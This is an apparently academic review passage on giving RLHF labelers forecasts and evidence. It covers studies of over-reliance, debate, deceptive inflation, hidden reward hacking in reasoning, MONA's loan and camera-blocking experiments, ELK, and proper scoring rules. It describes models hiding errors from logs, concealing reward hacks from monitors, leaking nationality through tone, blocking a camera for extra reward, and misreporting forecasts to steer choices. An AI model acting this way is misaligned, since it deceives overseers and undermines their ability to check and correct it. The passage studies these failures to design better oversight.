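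The more likely a search is to expose a mistake, the more confident someone should become after finding none. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. If the research finds nothing wrong, the probability should rise to $0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.7)$, or 81%. If research exposes only 5% of wrong answers, it should rise to just 76%. A layperson researching surgery may be closer to the second case, and so may a labeler looking for evidence against a forecast.

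Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes. Their experiment can't fully separate this bias from the difficulty of the subjects, because no group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer.

### Evidence without a verdict

If a model's answer biases the research that follows, the display could omit the answer and show only what the model found. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini assistant. Specially trained people had already determined whether each sentence was accurate.

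An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual participants without help.

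But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. The main comparison of displays used these sentences and had ten conditions, each with different participants (about 72 on average). One group had no help, eight saw different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw two opposing cases. The table shows individual accuracy for three conditions.

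| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row.) Quoted evidence helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right but caused serious over-reliance when it was wrong. A verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone produced a smaller drop that wasn't statistically significant. Search results without selected quotes made little difference, so the benefit seems to have come from selecting the quotes.

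Participants over-relied on the AI even though every display carried a warning that it could be misleading. A bonus for accuracy didn't prevent this either. The bonus made unassisted people more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without it), but people who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse than unassisted people on those sentences.

The advantage of evidence over no help is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Its $p$-value was 0.023, and if none of the nine displays worked and the tests were independent, there would still be a nearly one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong. Evidence alone also wasn't significantly better overall than evidence with reasoning and verdicts.

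The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, adding reasoning and verdicts would be better than showing evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than people with either display, so adding reasoning and verdicts would be the best choice only between those two figures. The rates would probably change on easier sentences, however.

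### Dividing the work, and what practice changed

Jain and colleagues also combined human and AI verdicts by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using a majority vote of people otherwise. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3% with unassisted people and 91.3% with people who saw evidence. The whole gain came from 280 sentences, about 15% of the set.

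The last two points may not all be due to the evidence. The assisted votes came from a later round open to all earlier participants, so some of the voters had practised. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

With practice, unassisted individuals improved from 75.1% accuracy on all the sentences in the first round to 82.7% in a third round with the same pool of people. In that round, they were right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences. Evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Combining practised people's answers with the AI's gave 90.3% accuracy when the people worked unassisted and 90.5% when they saw evidence.

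A display that helps new labelers may hinder the same people months later. Jain and colleagues compared groups rather than following each person, so the change could partly reflect which labelers kept coming back. Either way, a developer with experienced labelers can't rely on a test of the display with beginners.

Dividing work by confidence also needs an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Even with the best rule for dividing the work in each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of people or the AI, whichever was better. Accuracy could have been higher, because on 12.7% of all items, three unassisted people voting together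 were right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was wrong, but the rules couldn't identify those items.

### Rival answers and opposing arguments

Showing alternatives might also keep people from following one wrong answer. Shi and colleagues tested this with 416 people and 3,957 items. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. In another, a model divided the task into smaller questions and answered those it was confident about.

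| Accuracy of three people voting | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Three candidate answers, model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Smaller questions, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Smaller questions, model wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When the model's first choice was wrong but the correct answer was also shown, people who picked a listed answer chose the correct one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset and 16% on one about emotional conversations. They didn't know which candidate the model favored, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the reasons given for the wrong answer were more convincing. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the displays may not explain the whole difference.

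Debate extends critique by having two models argue for opposite answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. In the basic version, participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser assigned to argue for either the true or the false statement, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

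Some of the gain from debate may be due to its low starting point, since accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debates had confused everyone into guessing. An adviser that is wrong half the time is also a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the two methods as sources of reward labels without forcing the adviser to argue for false answers, and its result also favors debate.

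Two earlier tests were less encouraging. In Jain and colleagues' debate condition, participants saw one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". They didn't over-rely on either argument, but they scored 64.9%, no better than people without help. The display had twice as much text as any other, so they may have stopped reading. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who could question GPT-3.5 were right 69% of the time, or 73% if they also saw arguments for both answers, compared with 75% for the model alone.

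Debate was also unreliable when a model was the judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A display that helps human labelers may therefore not help model labelers.

Labelers who judge separately can correct one another, as long as they haven't all read the same critique. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, majority votes after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, and group discussion added nothing to individual accuracy. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a small example in which four people worked from one AI-written critique of a conference paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but they would cluster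 like this if the critique had replaced four separate opinions with one.

### Display rules for forecasts

None of these studies showed labelers a forecast of an answer's consequences. The rules below are inferences from the studies, so a developer should test each one before relying on it.

The results on evidence suggest showing labelers a forecast's grounds and comparable past cases before the forecast itself. For the cheap television, a labeler might first see that the listing omits the refresh rate and that 40 of 100 similar sets ran games smoothly. After recording a judgment, the labeler would see the forecast of 40%. The labeler could probably guess the forecast from the count, but could also inspect the cases and discount any that differ from this one. The display would not say which answer is better.

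A developer could test this rule by randomly assigning labelers to see the grounds alone, the grounds followed by the forecast, or the grounds, the forecast and a recommended answer. The items need known outcomes, and the developer should report accuracy separately for those where the forecast favored the better answer and those where it favored the worse one. In Shi and colleagues' study, overall averages would have hidden most of the harm.

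Showing labelers rival forecasts has weaker support, because opposing arguments helped in some experiments but candidate answers did not. If a developer tries it, two independent forecasts are probably better than two advocates, since advocates arguing "it will work" and "it will fail" give the labeler no particular reason to settle on an intermediate probability such as 40%. A fair test would compare the pair with a single forecast as long as both combined, to separate the effect of disagreement from that of extra reading.

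The third rule is to retest a display as labelers gain skill, by giving them a random share of items without it. Small harms take many judgments to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 74.1% to 70.0%, as Jain and colleagues found, a developer needs about 1,900 judgments each with and without the display, and more if each labeler's errors tend to cluster.

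## How a policy can earn approval through its forecasts

Most studies of critiques, evidence and other displays kept the AI's answers fixed and changed only what people saw with them. In training, the policy also changes in response to the ratings. If labelers more often approve answers with optimistic forecasts, training will make optimistic forecasts more common, whether or not they come true. A display that improved labels in a trial could therefore stop improving them once a policy has trained on those labels.

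### How training favors rosy forecasts

A policy can learn to make optimistic forecasts without any intention to deceive. Suppose it writes a forecast with each answer. For the same answer, it sometimes predicts success and sometimes warns of a problem, and labelers give higher ratings when it predicts success. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated text more likely, so the policy predicts success more often.

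With the usual penalty for straying from the original model, the policy that scores best overall is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\eta}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is how often the original model writes $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\eta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes the rosy version 10% of the time, and that version scores one point higher. With $\eta = 0.25$, training multiplies its odds by $e^4$, or about 55, and the trained policy writes it 86% of the time.

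The formula has no term for whether the forecast came true, so accuracy matters only if labelers notice false forecasts and mark them down. If they do this often enough that the rosy version's average score falls below the cautious version's, the same formula makes the rosy version rarer.

### Four routes to undeserved approval

A policy that writes its own forecasts has the most direct influence on them, but a separate forecaster does not remove the problem.

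| Route | Example in the television shop | Does RLHS close it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes the forecast | The chatbot predicts that games will run smoothly | Yes, because a world model predicts the outcome |
| The policy's text sways a separate forecaster | The forecaster reads the chatbot's claim of 120 frames a second and predicts a happy customer | Yes, if the forecaster never sees the conversation |
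| The policy finds actions on which the forecaster is too optimistic | The chatbot recommends a brand that the forecaster overrates | No |
| The predicted scene looks good but the unseen facts are bad | The forecast shows smooth games, but not that the set records conversations in the room | No |

An RLHS chatbot can still claim that games will run smoothly, but the labeler then sees the outcome the world model predicts, which may contradict the claim. This only works for claims the simulation covers. If the simulation covers only picture quality and the chatbot also praises the warranty, the labeler sees no outcome that could contradict that praise.

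When a copy of the policy's own model simulates the outcome, as in one of the *RLHS* experiments, developers must also keep that copy fixed to isolate it from training on approval. If that training also updated the simulator, its predictions could shift toward whatever labelers like.

Isolation doesn't stop a policy from finding actions that the forecaster overrates. If the forecaster makes the same error about an action every time, a policy that can choose among actions can favor the overrated ones, so even errors that are random across actions no longer cancel out over many labels.

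Suppose 100 products are equally good, and the forecaster's errors about them follow a bell curve with a typical size of 1 point. The average error is close to zero, but the most overrated product will look about 2.5 points better than it is. A policy trained on the resulting ratings will learn to recommend that product. With 10,000 products, the largest overestimate would be about 3.9 points.

The forecaster can still be useful. If the 100 products also differ in real quality by a typical 1 point, the one with the best forecast will appear about 3.5 points above average, and about 1.8 of those points will be real. But a developer who measured the forecaster's accuracy on randomly chosen products would greatly underestimate its error on the ones the policy recommends.

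### Approval when 30% of actions are good

How much a policy can gain from its forecasts also depends on how labelers treat them. Suppose 30% of the actions a policy proposes are good, and the policy can tell which ones but the labeler can't. The labeler approves an action if it has at least a 50% chance of being good, which is the right threshold if approving a good action gains 1 and approving a bad one loses 1. Without forecasts, the labeler would reject everything.

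| Case | Actions approved | Share of approved actions that are good | Net gain per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecasts | 30% | 100% | 30 |
| Labeler believes every forecast | 100% | 30% | −40 |
| Optimal Bayesian persuasion | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| Labeler rightly ignores cheap talk | 0% | – | 0 |

When the policy's forecasts are honest, the labeler believes them and is right to do so. But if the labeler believes every forecast and the policy aims only for approval, the policy predicts success every time.

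Bayesian persuasion comes from an economics paper of that name by Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor trying to convince a judge. It assumes that the policy commits in advance to a rule for what it will forecast, and that the labeler knows the rule and reasons correctly. If 30 of every 100 actions are good, the policy wins the most approval by predicting success for all 30 and for 30 of the 70 bad ones. An action predicted to succeed then has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for approval. If the policy predicted success for one more bad action, the labeler would reject every action with that forecast. The labeler judges the odds correctly but does no better than they would by ignoring the forecasts.

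Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs, nobody can check them and the sender can't commit to a rule. In this example, the policy benefits from approval whether the action is good or bad, so it would always send whichever message won approval. A labeler who understands this learns nothing from any message, still thinks each action has a 30% chance of being good, and rejects them all, including the 30 good actions that the policy could identify.

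RLHF doesn't match any of these cases exactly, because labelers' trust can lag behind changes in the policy. Labelers who found an earlier version's forecasts reliable may keep believing the policy's forecasts after training has made them more optimistic, which pushes approval toward 100%. Once labelers notice the change, they may stop believing the accurate forecasts too.

The gain from persuasion depends on the labeler giving a yes-or-no verdict. If the labeler instead reported the probability that each action was good, the average under optimal persuasion would be 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as with honest forecasts. Developers can therefore reduce the reward for this persuasion by collecting probabilities instead of verdicts. This doesn't help with a labeler who believes everything, who would report 100% for every action.

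### Labelers who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version of this result. If a labeler knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly, RLHF would maximise the true return even if the labeler saw only part of the outcome. They consider such a labeler unrealistic and mostly study labelers who know less.

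In their main example, an agent installs software and the labeler sees only a log. The agent can hide error messages, so a silent log could mean either that it skipped a step or that the step failed and it hid the failure. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping the step is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user finds out later. If labelers think there is a probability $p$ that silence means a hidden failure, they value a silent log at $-6p$ on average. A hidden failure then earns a better rating than a visible one whenever $p$ is below 83%, so training favors hiding errors unless labelers are already very suspicious.

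Lang and colleagues call the true value of a sequence of events its return, and compare it with the return the labeler expects after seeing the observable part. Let $J$ be the policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average of what labelers expect. If $\bar E^+$ is the average amount by which labelers overestimate and $\bar E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

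Standard RLHF maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose it produces a policy that looks better to labelers than the best policy but is actually worse. Its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower, so the left side of the equation is larger for this policy than for the best one. The right side must be larger too, so labelers overestimate this policy more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy.

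The first result is called deceptive inflation. The second, overjustification, means giving up something of real value to avoid looking bad. In the paper's example, a PhD student has an hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it describing last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the labeler sees, and that comparison data is unlimited.

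Labelers who suspect hidden failures cause a different problem. In one simulated test, the installation would rarely succeed, so the agent should have skipped it. But the labeler would have suspected a hidden failure if the log showed no errors, so the agent learned to attempt the installation with the errors visible. Standard RLHF did not find the best behaviour in any of the four small tests that Lang and colleagues report. When they built the labeler's beliefs into the reward learning, the agent found the best behaviour in three, one of them by luck, according to their theory. Developers would find this hard to copy because they would have to know what each labeler believes.

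A forecast could help by giving the labeler information that is missing from the log. But the theorem doesn't cover an AI that reports its own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and tells them the balance is growing when it is falling. A policy that writes its own forecasts is similar, because it also supplies information used to judge it.

### Accurate predictions of a misleading picture

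A forecast can also mislead when it correctly predicts what the labeler will see. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studied this problem in its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. If a plan lets someone take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, the model correctly predicts an image of a diamond, and the labeler approves the plan.

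Forecasting the camera images more accurately wouldn't help. Predicting more kinds of evidence, such as the vault's weight or sounds, would make the theft harder to hide, but a plan that affected every sensor would still look good.

To predict the image correctly, the model may have to represent the theft internally. ARC therefore asks whether developers could train a "reporter" that uses the model's internal representations to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. They could train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, but two reporters would fit those cases equally well. One answers from the model's internal representations, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, and people would mislabel those cases.

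Xu and colleagues could see when a cup fell, so they could repair their robot simulators with recordings of real failures. ARC is concerned with cases where nobody can tell whether a failure has occurred. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

### What happened when researchers trained models

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes mistakes harder to spot. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People judged the models' outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

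Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models barely became more accurate. People's error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share of wrong answers to questions they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

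These numbers are no longer good evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, which may explain much of the result. They corrected and repeated one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They didn't repeat the others, and one failed replication doesn't show that the effect never occurs. Training on approval still gives a model an incentive to mislead.

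Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives a more recent example of what happens when disclosing a problem lowers a model's reward. It analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

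If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty itself probably reduced disclosure.

A forecast written by a policy could deteriorate in the same way. If an honest warning lowers the rating, the policy can raise its reward by choosing a safer action or by leaving out the warning, and leaving it out is often easier. This is an inference, because Google's result concerns reasoning, not predictions for labelers. But it is a good reason not to let a policy's reward depend on how pleasant its own forecast sounds.

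### Rewarding only what an overseer can endorse in advance

Showing labelers simulated outcomes makes it harder to win approval with a persuasive answer. But *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) argues that it brings back another problem, in which an agent may take an early step that makes a later step look better than it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning will reinforce the early step because the final reward was high, even if nobody understands the plan.

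Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the connection between an action and later rewards. In state $s$, the two methods choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\text{ordinary training: } r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\text{later rewards}], \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment, made before seeing the result, of how much the action will help later. An overseer can approve of thorough software tests because they expect them to be useful. The agent earns nothing for tests that happen to make its later code look good.

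Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, with the same rewards at each step. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not whether they covered the whole problem. After ordinary training, the model wrote very simple tests and code that passed them but did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training, but its code did better on the thorough tests.

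In the second setting, the model wrote a summary of a loan application that was meant to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

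One pair of summaries shows how the information got through. A Welsh teacher and an English teacher each had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The model described the Welsh teacher's finances favorably but warned that the English teacher's narrow margin needed careful consideration. An overseer who read either summary alone could easily have approved it.

The monitor probably didn't teach the model to hide nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still left them out. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid the subject before training. Google's comparison of two runs is therefore better evidence that penalties reduce disclosure.

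The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for extra reward, but the MONA agent didn't. When the overseer's judgments were less accurate, agents had to optimise over more steps to perform well, but some settings still gave good performance without tampering even when the judgments were very noisy.

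In another experiment on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues kept MONA's short horizon but based approval for each summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Basing approval on a simulated result, rather than on whether the summary seemed sound, was enough to bring the problem back.

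### What MONA costs

A MONA agent won't learn even an excellent strategy if its overseer can't see why it's good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in a 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake, so an overseer would probably have given it a low score. When the final reward is trustworthy, as in Go, MONA lowers performance without any benefit. In their early 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

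MONA also doesn't address deception within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well. They add that this kind of exploitation is more likely if the agent can explain its action before approval, and a forecast written by the policy is such an explanation.

### The dispute over hindsight

The shopping experiments support using hindsight. Customers approved of the chatbot's false claim about a television, and showing them the outcome corrected that approval. MONA would not have changed it, because the claim was a single step.

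In the study with 200 people, the ratings people gave the RLHS chatbot before learning the outcome were correlated with how well it had served them ($p = 5 \times 10^{-4}$), while ratings of the immediate-feedback chatbot showed no significant correlation ($p = 0.47$). Training on simulated outcomes may therefore also make first impressions more reliable.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that foresight feedback, combined with other methods to catch single-step deception, will be safer for future systems that outperform people. One method they name is scalable oversight, which helps overseers judge work they could not judge alone. But the studies of critiques and debate gave mixed evidence on such help, and a labeler who can't foresee an action's outcome has no good grounds for endorsing the action.

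The two sets of experiments are consistent. In the loan task, the simulated decision-maker read the model's summary, so the policy's text could affect the outcome, and the scoring treated biased decisions as correct. In the shop, the world model was never given the conversation, and the outcome was a fact that mattered to the customer. Hindsight worked when the simulation was isolated from the policy's text and the outcome was a good measure of success, and failed when neither was true. The experiments don't show what happens when only one of these conditions holds, and such cases are likely to be common. For example, a simulation of how a landlord responds to a letter has to include the letter's text, even if everyone agrees on what a good outcome would be.

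Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. They regard an overseer's own prediction as relatively safe, a full simulation as much less safe, and reliance on a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market, as somewhere in between. A forecast shown to a labeler also falls in between. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. Labelers should therefore see a forecast of what will happen and why, not just the predicted score.

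Developers could give each action the lower of two ratings, one from before the labeler sees the outcome and one from after. A persuasive answer with a bad result would then score badly, as would a baffling plan with a good result, but the loan problem would remain. Suppose a labeler gives both a neutral summary and a biased one 0.9 in advance, then rates them 0.7 and 1.0 after seeing the simulated decisions. The lower ratings are 0.7 for the neutral summary and 0.9 for the biased one, so training would still favor bias. Developers could instead use outcomes only to correct the forecaster, not to reward the policy, but this might gradually teach the forecaster to predict the same flawed measure of success.

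## Training and checking the forecaster

If developers keep the forecaster separate from the policy, they need a separate signal to train it. If they train it on labelers' approval, its forecasts will drift toward whatever labelers like to read. The alternative is to compare each forecast with what happened and reward accuracy. This works well for weather forecasts, which don't change the weather, but less well for forecasts shown to labelers. Those forecasts influence which option people try, and an option nobody tries has no outcome to compare with the forecast.

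### Scores that reward honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability $f$ that an event will happen, and $y$ is 1 if it then happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two common ways to score the forecast are

$$\text{Brier loss} = (f-y)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic loss} = \begin{cases} -\ln f & \text{if it happens} \\ -\ln(1-f) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

Lower is better for both. If the true probability is $p$, the average Brier loss is

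$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero only when $f = p$. The second is the unpredictability of the event itself, which the forecast can't reduce. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest average loss only by reporting the true probability, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. If a television has a 40% chance of running games smoothly, a forecast of 40% has an average loss of 0.24, and a forecast of 90% has an average loss of 0.49. The logarithmic loss is also strictly proper, because its average, $-p\ln f - (1-p)\ln(1-f)$, is lowest only at $f = p$.

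Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the loss were the distance between $f$ and $y$, the average loss for the television would be $0.4(1-f) + 0.6f = 0.4 + 0.2f$, which is lowest when the forecast is 0%. Training would therefore teach the forecaster to forecast 0% for anything less likely than not.

The two proper scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 1%, the Brier loss is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. After a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier loss is still about 1, but the logarithmic loss is 6.9. Developers already use the logarithmic loss to train language models to predict text, so they can use the same loss to train them on forecasts with known outcomes.

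### When only the chosen option counts

Suppose a labeler chooses between option A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and option B, which succeeds 10% of the time. The labeler picks the option with the better forecast, someone carries it out, and the developer scores that option's forecast.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Labeler's choice | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 0.24 |
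| 5% | 10% | B | 0.09 |

The forecaster gets a better score by misreporting A, because B's failure is easier to predict. The logarithmic loss has the same problem (the loss is 0.67 for an honest forecast and 0.33 for a false one). Nobody discovers the false forecast, because nobody tries A. The forecast for B is accurate, so a developer who checked only the options people tried would find the forecaster perfectly calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time.

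Othman and Sandholm described this failure in 2010 and proved that if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee an honest forecast for the best option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a road where traffic jams are hard to predict. If a forecaster predicts a terrible jam there, every driver takes a more predictable road, and nobody finds out that the first road would have been clear.

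Whether a model learns to misreport depends on how developers train it. If they fit it to a fixed record of past outcomes, misreporting brings no benefit, because the forecasts can't change the record. But Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that steering could still arise if a model searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers select among models by their scores. A developer who ran two forecasters on live decisions and kept the one with the lower loss would keep the one that misreports A. A fixed record also contains no outcomes for options that people rejected, so nothing corrects the forecasts for those.

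### Repairing the incentive

One remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide each score by that chance. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will study every topic equally if any question might be graded and questions less likely to be graded count for proportionally more.

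Suppose the labeler takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other one 10%. If the forecaster misreports A as 5%, its average loss on A is $(0.05-0.6)^2 + 0.24$, or about 0.54.

| | Honest about A | Misreports A |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without dividing by the chance | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Loss after dividing by the chance | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, because the forecaster can still lower its average loss by misreporting. Dividing each loss by the probability that its option was chosen makes the average loss equal the sum of the losses on both options, whichever one the labeler prefers. The forecaster then minimizes its loss by reporting its actual predictions for both.

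Choosing at random means the decision maker sometimes takes the worse option, which here lowers the success rate from 60% to 55%. Choosing at random less often reduces this loss but makes the scores noisier, since a score divided by 0.01 can be 100 times as large as usual. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a very bad option at random. For example, nobody should install a patch that may leak customer data just to encourage honest forecasts.

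Labeling has an advantage here over business decisions, because nobody has to act on the labeler's preference. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) traces the problem to cases where the decision maker always follows the advice and observes only the chosen option. A developer can avoid this by tossing a coin to decide which of two acceptable answers a user receives, whatever the labeler preferred. Both answers then have the same chance of a follow-up, and the scores need no correction. Half the users in the sample get the worse answer, so the method is suitable only where a worse answer does little harm.

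Another approach is to reward the forecaster for good results instead of accuracy. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an option and receives a share of the value it produces. If a success is worth 1, and the expert expects 0.6 per share from recommending A and 0.1 from B, the expert recommends A. Offering further shares at rising prices also reveals how good the expert thinks A is, because the expert will buy at any price up to 0.6. Othman and Sandholm had earlier described a special case.

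Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can't also give the expert a strict incentive to report anything beyond the expected value, such as the chance of a particular outcome. The labeler would learn that an answer has an expected value of 7, but not whether that means a certain 7 or a gamble between 20 and −6. The developer also needs to know how valuable each outcome is, which the labeler's feedback was supposed to provide. If labelers' ratings supply those values, the forecaster is again rewarded for getting approval.

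Boeken and colleagues combine the two kinds of reward by adding a bonus for accuracy to the value obtained. The bonus is small enough that a forecaster can't raise its score by steering toward a worse option. With a bonus of 0.4 times (1 − Brier loss), a forecaster that is honest about A and B scores $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.76 = 0.90$, while one that steers toward B scores $0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.91 = 0.46$. But the bonus has to stay below the smallest gap in value between any two options, so it can hardly reward accuracy at all if some options are almost equally good.

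They also propose subtracting the part of the loss that no forecaster could avoid. If $n$ similar cases with the same forecast $f$ have a success rate of $\hat p$, the estimated error is

$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The second term corrects for chance variation in $\hat p$. An honest forecaster scores zero on average for both A and B, so it gains nothing by steering the labeler toward the more predictable one. But the method doesn't penalize steering, because the false forecast for A still isn't scored. It also needs several cases similar enough to share one probability, which is easier to arrange for televisions than for letters to landlords.

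If the policy makes its own forecasts, the labeler's choice also affects its reward. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts in this position, and Chen and colleagues describe the solution as compensating them for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests. For a policy trained on approval, that would mean adding back to its reward the approval it loses by giving an honest warning, though using a separate forecaster is simpler.

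### Competing forecasters

Hudson has two or more forecasters compete. Each forecaster's score is its accuracy on the chosen option minus the average accuracy of the others. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probabilities for options A and B. If both are honest, the labeler picks A and each scores zero. If a false forecast moved the labeler to B, both would be equally accurate about B and again score zero, so steering the labeler brings no advantage.

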